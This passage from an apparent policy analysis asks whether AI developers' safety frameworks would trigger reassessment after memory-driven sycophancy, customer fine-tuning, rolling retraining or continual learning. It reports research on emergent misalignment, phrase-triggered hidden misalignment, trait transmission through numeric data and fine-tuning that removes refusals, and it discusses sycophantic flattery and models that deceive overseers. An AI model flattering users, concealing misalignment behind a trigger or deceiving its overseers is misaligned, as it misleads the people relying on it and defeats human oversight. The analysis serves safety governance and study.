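Anthropic's policy has no threshold for persuasion, so the closest is its threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. A sycophantic assistant is misaligned in a broad sense, because it seeks the user's approval when its developer wanted honest help. Because the sycophancy appears only with certain user profiles, it also resembles what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment.

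The threshold itself is much narrower, because it requires both heavy reliance and extensive access to sensitive assets. A student's chatbot meets at most the first condition. An agent that helps run a bank's computer systems could meet both, and its flattery would become a safety problem if it had learned to approve whatever its supervisor proposed. Anthropic would then have good reason to discuss the problem in a Risk Report, although the drift alone wouldn't require a separate analysis.

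### One user's assistant over a year

Suppose a woman uses an assistant with memory to plan a restaurant. If evaluators had asked it 100 questions in January in which she was mistaken, it would have wrongly agreed with her 15 times. As it stores more about how much the project means to her, that number rises by two a month, reaching 37 in December. She invests her savings on its advice and loses them.

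No company would have to run a new assessment at any point in the year. None of OpenAI's tracked categories covers the harm. If launching the memory feature had brought the product into scope, evaluators would have tested its abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, but would not have tested it for flattery. At Google DeepMind, there has been no post-training run, threat actor or severe harm. Anthropic's next Risk Report would cover the model, but probably not this behaviour.

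She might not complain either, because an assistant that agrees with her is pleasant to use. She is in a worse position than the biotechnology firm in the stored-lessons case, because the firm at least knew that the agent had changed.

A defender of the frameworks could reply that they exist to prevent catastrophes, and that ordinary product testing and consumer law should deal with bad business advice. That is a good reply for almost every user, but it fails if the user can cause a catastrophe herself, for example if she controls a power grid and her assistant stops questioning her decisions.

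Personalization could also weaken the safeguards that the frameworks rely on. If a stored profile describes someone as a trusted virologist, a model that has become sycophantic might answer a question it would refuse from a stranger. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this. If OpenAI found reasonable evidence that this happens, it would have to review its safeguards, even though the original change was only to the model's manner.

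### The same shift across ten million users

Suppose the same product has ten million users, and each asks one question a week that calls for correction. If profiles raise inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, roughly the average in the newer study, users receive 700,000 more bad answers a week, or about 36 million a year.

Most of them will do no harm. If one in a million contributes to a death, perhaps by encouraging someone to stop taking medicine, that is about 36 deaths a year. If one in 10,000 does, it is about 3,600, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Whether the harm is "severe" depends almost entirely on the true rate, which nobody knows.

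Scale could therefore satisfy the condition about harm, but the other conditions would still have to be met. OpenAI doesn't track persuasion, and thousands of separate deaths over a year are not instantaneous. Its governance framework uses a lower figure, more than 50 deaths, but only for a single incident, and a year of bad advice probably doesn't count as one. Google DeepMind could add up the expected harm across users, because its definition doesn't require a single event, but it would still have to find misuse and a substantial power to change beliefs.

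Deliberate use of the profiles would change the answer more than scale would. If a government used the ten million profiles to influence an election, the case would fit Google DeepMind's definition of misuse and OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation. Evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests the profiles might add little to the campaign, but even a small average effect can matter in a close election.

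The problem is easier to notice when it affects many users, because complaints accumulate, journalists find cases, and the developer can see the average answer change. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because everyone received the same update at once. A shift caused by memory would be harder to notice because it would reach users at different times, and the developer would have no earlier version to restore.

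Before launch, developers could run their sycophancy tests with a range of invented profiles to look for sycophancy caused by personalization. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 57.8% of the cases it attributed to personalization came from questions that produced sycophancy with at least three-quarters of the profiles. Testing such a question with three random profiles would have at least a 98% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.25³). Only 5.5% of cases came from questions that produced sycophancy with a quarter of the profiles or fewer. Those are much easier to miss. If a question produces sycophancy with one profile in 20, three random profiles would reveal it only about 14% of the time.

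## Would fine-tuning or continuous training after release trigger a new assessment?

Further training of a released model would sometimes trigger a new assessment, most clearly when Google DeepMind finishes a training run on one of its own models. None of the three frameworks clearly requires testing a model after a customer has trained it further. Google DeepMind's rule depends on a training run finishing, so it is unclear when it would apply to a model that is trained continuously.

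Unlike saved notes and user profiles, training after release changes the model's weights, so the developer can't argue that the model is still the one it tested.

### When customers fine-tune a released model

Some developers fine-tune a model on a customer's examples and host the resulting private version. Others publish the weights, so anyone can train the model on their own machines.

OpenAI would probably have to assess a model when it first offers a fine-tuning service, because "enabling finetuning" is one of its examples of a change in deployment conditions. It has no clear duty to test again each time a customer finishes a training job, because the footnote on fine-tuned models covers those that "we" (OpenAI) fine-tune. A customer's version could still count as a new deployment, since OpenAI hosts it, but OpenAI would have to assess it only if it had some reason to think the version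 might reach a threshold.

Google DeepMind promises its brief check "upon the completion of a post-training run" but doesn't specify whose run. It probably didn't mean to include customers' fine-tuning jobs on Google's servers. Those are post-training runs in the ordinary sense, but the surrounding text is about successive versions that the company itself deploys.

Anthropic's trigger for public releases doesn't cover a version that only one customer can use. Anthropic could discuss a fine-tuning service in a Risk Report as one of its "actions", but it wouldn't have to examine each customer's version.

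Developers can do more than their frameworks require. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024, it said it continuously ran automated safety evaluations on customers' fine-tuned models. This is practical for a hosted service because the developer holds the weights and can disable an unsafe model.

Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that other parties will "make and implement their own decisions" about keeping their systems safe. Most of these parties have no safety framework, so the public can count only on the assessment the developer does before release.

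### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released the weights of its two gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous the larger model could become if a skilled, well-funded attacker fine-tuned it for biology or cyberattacks. The researchers made such versions inside OpenAI and never released them.

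OpenAI compared the results with its own o3, a closed model it had placed below its High threshold, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was probably below High too. If it was no better than existing open models, releasing it would give attackers little they didn't already have.

In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and on that one it led by one point. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference. The model stayed below o3 on every test, and none of the models completed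 a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is the best public example of an assessment that covers changes after release, because evaluators tested the worst version they could make as well as the one OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of its weaknesses. Their training datasets were fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably exaggerated gpt-oss's advance over them and so made the assessment more cautious.

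The margin in biology may also have been thin. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A single study can't cover better fine-tuning methods invented later. OpenAI could repeat the tests with those methods, but it couldn't withdraw the weights it had already released.

### How narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly

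A customer with no bad intentions can also make a model worse in areas unrelated to the training. Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then asked it about unrelated matters. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as endorsing the enslavement of humans, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

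The effect disappeared when the requests were for insecure code to use in a computer security class, so the code alone wasn't the cause. In another version of the experiment, the model wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to other questions only when they contained the phrase too, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

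Other researchers have since found the effect after many kinds of training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and several other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured it in three models, each fine-tuned in one narrow area, by asking questions from outside that area. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports the effect at lower rates after training on preferences that weren't malicious.

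| Source | Subject of the fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | About 20% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Medicine | 26.8% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Finance | 34.5% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Sports | 27.3% |
| *Position* | Aesthetic preferences | 5.88% of coherent answers |
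| *Position* | Scatological preferences | 4.52% of coherent answers |

The studies used different models, questions and definitions of misalignment, so the rates aren't directly comparable. *Position* treats its own figures as evidence that harmless training can cause the effect, and notes that another team found a rate of only 4.01% after training on misaligned code. But an AI model scored the answers, and some that it marked as misaligned may just have been strange.

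Most customers probably face little risk. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A shop that trains a model on its old support emails is at less risk than a firm whose training examples contain many mistakes. Subtle mistakes had slightly more effect than obvious ones.

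Screening the training data won't catch every problem. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, even though the data it was trained on contained only numbers.

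Testing the finished model is more promising. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished misaligned models from normal ones and sometimes appeared before the misalignment showed in the models' answers. They also found that training on about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. The problem therefore looks fairly easy to find and fix for a developer that hosts its customers' versions.

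The frameworks don't require the developer to check a fine-tuned model for misalignment. Capability tests and general benchmarks could miss it, because the misaligned version may be no better at biology or hacking than the original. OpenAI comes closest to addressing this, through its "Undermining Safeguards" Research Category. If a model rated High or Critical is found to be inclined to deceive its overseers or sabotage its safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards has to hold up despite that inclination. This requirement applies only after someone discovers the inclination, and in a customer's private version that is most likely to be the customer.

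### Companies that retrain a model every few hours

Rolling retraining is already in commercial use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025) describes how the company retrains Tab by reinforcement learning on whether users accept its suggestions. At the time, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and releasing a new checkpoint and collecting enough data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

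Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In March 2026 it described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent, that produced a new version as often as every five hours.

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't bind Cursor, so it would have to decide for itself whether to test these versions for dangerous capabilities. A model that suggests the next few lines of code is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but an agent that works on its own for hours deserves more attention because programming skills overlap with hacking skills.

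If one of the three companies retrained a flagship model this way, the duty would fall on that company. If it released a checkpoint every two hours, it would release about 360 versions during a month-long assessment.

So far the three companies seem to release their main models in separate batches, usually weeks apart. But OpenAI trained the sycophantic version of GPT-4o partly on users' ratings. A company that retrained on such ratings every few hours would have much less time to notice a problem like this in one version before the next replaced it.

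Rolling retraining still produces separate checkpoints, and each short run ends, so Google DeepMind's check could apply after every run. The company could instead test a sample, because it promises only to check "various checkpoints". Sampling is reasonable if each version differs only slightly from the last, but it makes the choice of baseline important.

### Twenty-six updates of 2% each

Suppose a company updates a released model every two weeks, and each update makes it 2% better at some dangerous skill. Because each gain builds on the last, the model is about 67% better after a year (1.02²⁶ ≈ 1.67).

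Suppose a model starts at 100 on an invented scale, the capability threshold is 150, and the company does a full assessment whenever it measures a gain of at least 10%. The model passes the threshold in October, when the 21st update brings it to about 152. Whether the company ever does a full assessment depends on which earlier version it compares each update with.

| Rule | Full assessments in the year | Ability when assessed | What happens at the threshold |
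|---|---|---|---|
| Retest after a 10% gain over the previous version | None | – | Nobody notices |
| Retest after a 10% gain over the last version assessed | 5 | 110, 122, 135, 149, 164 | Evaluators see 149 two weeks before the model passes 150 |
| Retest every six months | 2 | 129, 167 | Evaluators find out ten weeks late |

Under the first rule, each comparison shows a gain of 2%, however much the model has improved in total, so the company could follow the rule for ten years and never run a full assessment. Under the second rule, the fifth update triggers one, because four updates produce a total gain of 8.2% and five produce 10.4%. Gains are then measured from the version just assessed.

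A distant baseline also makes gains easier to measure. Suppose a model first scores 40% on a test of 200 questions. One update adds 0.8 points, or fewer than two questions, while chance alone typically moves such a score by about 3.5 points, so no evaluator could reliably detect the effect of a single update. After ten updates the model has gained 8.8 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance. A company that wants to react to gains of 10% would still need a longer test, because a 10% gain on this one is only about 4 points, which the model reaches after five updates.

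Google DeepMind's framework follows the second rule, though the company's staff decide how large a gain counts as material. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closest to the third rule, but they don't require new tests. OpenAI's clause on incremental updates doesn't name a baseline, so someone could compare each version with the one before and find only a 2% change each time. OpenAI could fix this by naming the last assessed version as the baseline in the rewrite that Constantin reported.

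The example assumes steady progress, but real updates are less regular. Claude Opus 4.1 did worse than Opus 4 on some tests. If gains and losses in the dangerous skill cancel out, the second rule costs almost nothing, because the total never reaches 10%. If they don't, five full assessments a year would be expensive. A company could, however, run a short automated test on each update and run the full assessment only when the total gain is large.

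Wallace and colleagues warn of similar drift across separate models. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than those already available, every release looks acceptable by comparison. A series of such releases could still bring open models to High or Critical "without any clear step change improvements". They therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute risk as well as what it adds to existing risk. The same advice applies to successive updates of one product.

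### Training that never ends

Some researchers want a model's weights to change as it works, rather than in separate updates. This is still research, and as of late 2026 no large developer appears to have released a general assistant that learns this way.

One well-known attempt is *Self-Adapting Language Models*, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2025. Their model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and fine-tunes itself on them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for notes that lead to better answers later. When the model answered questions without seeing the passage again, it got 47.0% right after training on its notes, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones, which would be a serious problem in a product.

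In November 2025, Google researchers proposed a different approach called Nested Learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Parts that change often can absorb recent information while parts that rarely change preserve older knowledge, which should reduce forgetting. The researchers tested the idea in a design called Hope, using models far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

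If such a system reached the public, Google DeepMind's check would be hard to apply, because the company does it when a post-training run is complete and a system that learns continuously never completes one. Google DeepMind could declare that a run ends every week, and the check would then work well enough, but it would be triggered by the calendar, at an interval the company chose itself.

Looser wording in Google DeepMind's framework would still apply. The company says it manages risk "as appropriate" on various versions of a model, before and after deployment. A careful evaluator could cite this as a reason to test a model that keeps learning, but it wouldn't require a test at any particular time.

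Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, a model near a threshold that is constantly learning would be an updated deployment at every moment. Read literally, the framework would require OpenAI to test such a model before each change to its weights, which is impossible. OpenAI would more likely assess the learning feature once, before launch, as a significant change in deployment conditions.

The timing of assessments works better under Anthropic's policy, because a coverage date doesn't depend on training having finished. A Risk Report must cover every public model as it exists on that date, so evaluators could save a copy of the weights and test it. The model would keep learning during the tests and might be very different by the next report, but Anthropic would at least have to report on it again within six months.

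Separate weights for each user would make assessment harder. The developer would be responsible for testing because it runs the learning process, even though the user supplies the material. If a product had ten million users, each with a slightly different model, running a one-minute automated check once on every model would take about 7,000 machines a full day, and the results would soon be out of date. Anthropic allows itself to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping, but evaluators would first need to establish that the users' models are similar.

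Testing a random sample would find common problems but could miss rare ones. If one version in 1,000 had become dangerous, a sample of 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one in a million had, the chance would be about 0.3%. Those rare versions may matter most, because someone who wanted a dangerous model would teach it dangerous things.

A better approach, borrowed from the gpt-oss study, would be to test the learning process itself before launch. Evaluators would train copies of the model on the most worrying material a user could plausibly supply, then run the usual tests on those copies. If the most dangerous copy stayed well below every threshold, the developer could let the released model learn as much as the copies had, then pause learning until evaluators had tested more. None of the three frameworks requires this, but it would set a definite point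 at which someone has to reassess a model that trains continuously.
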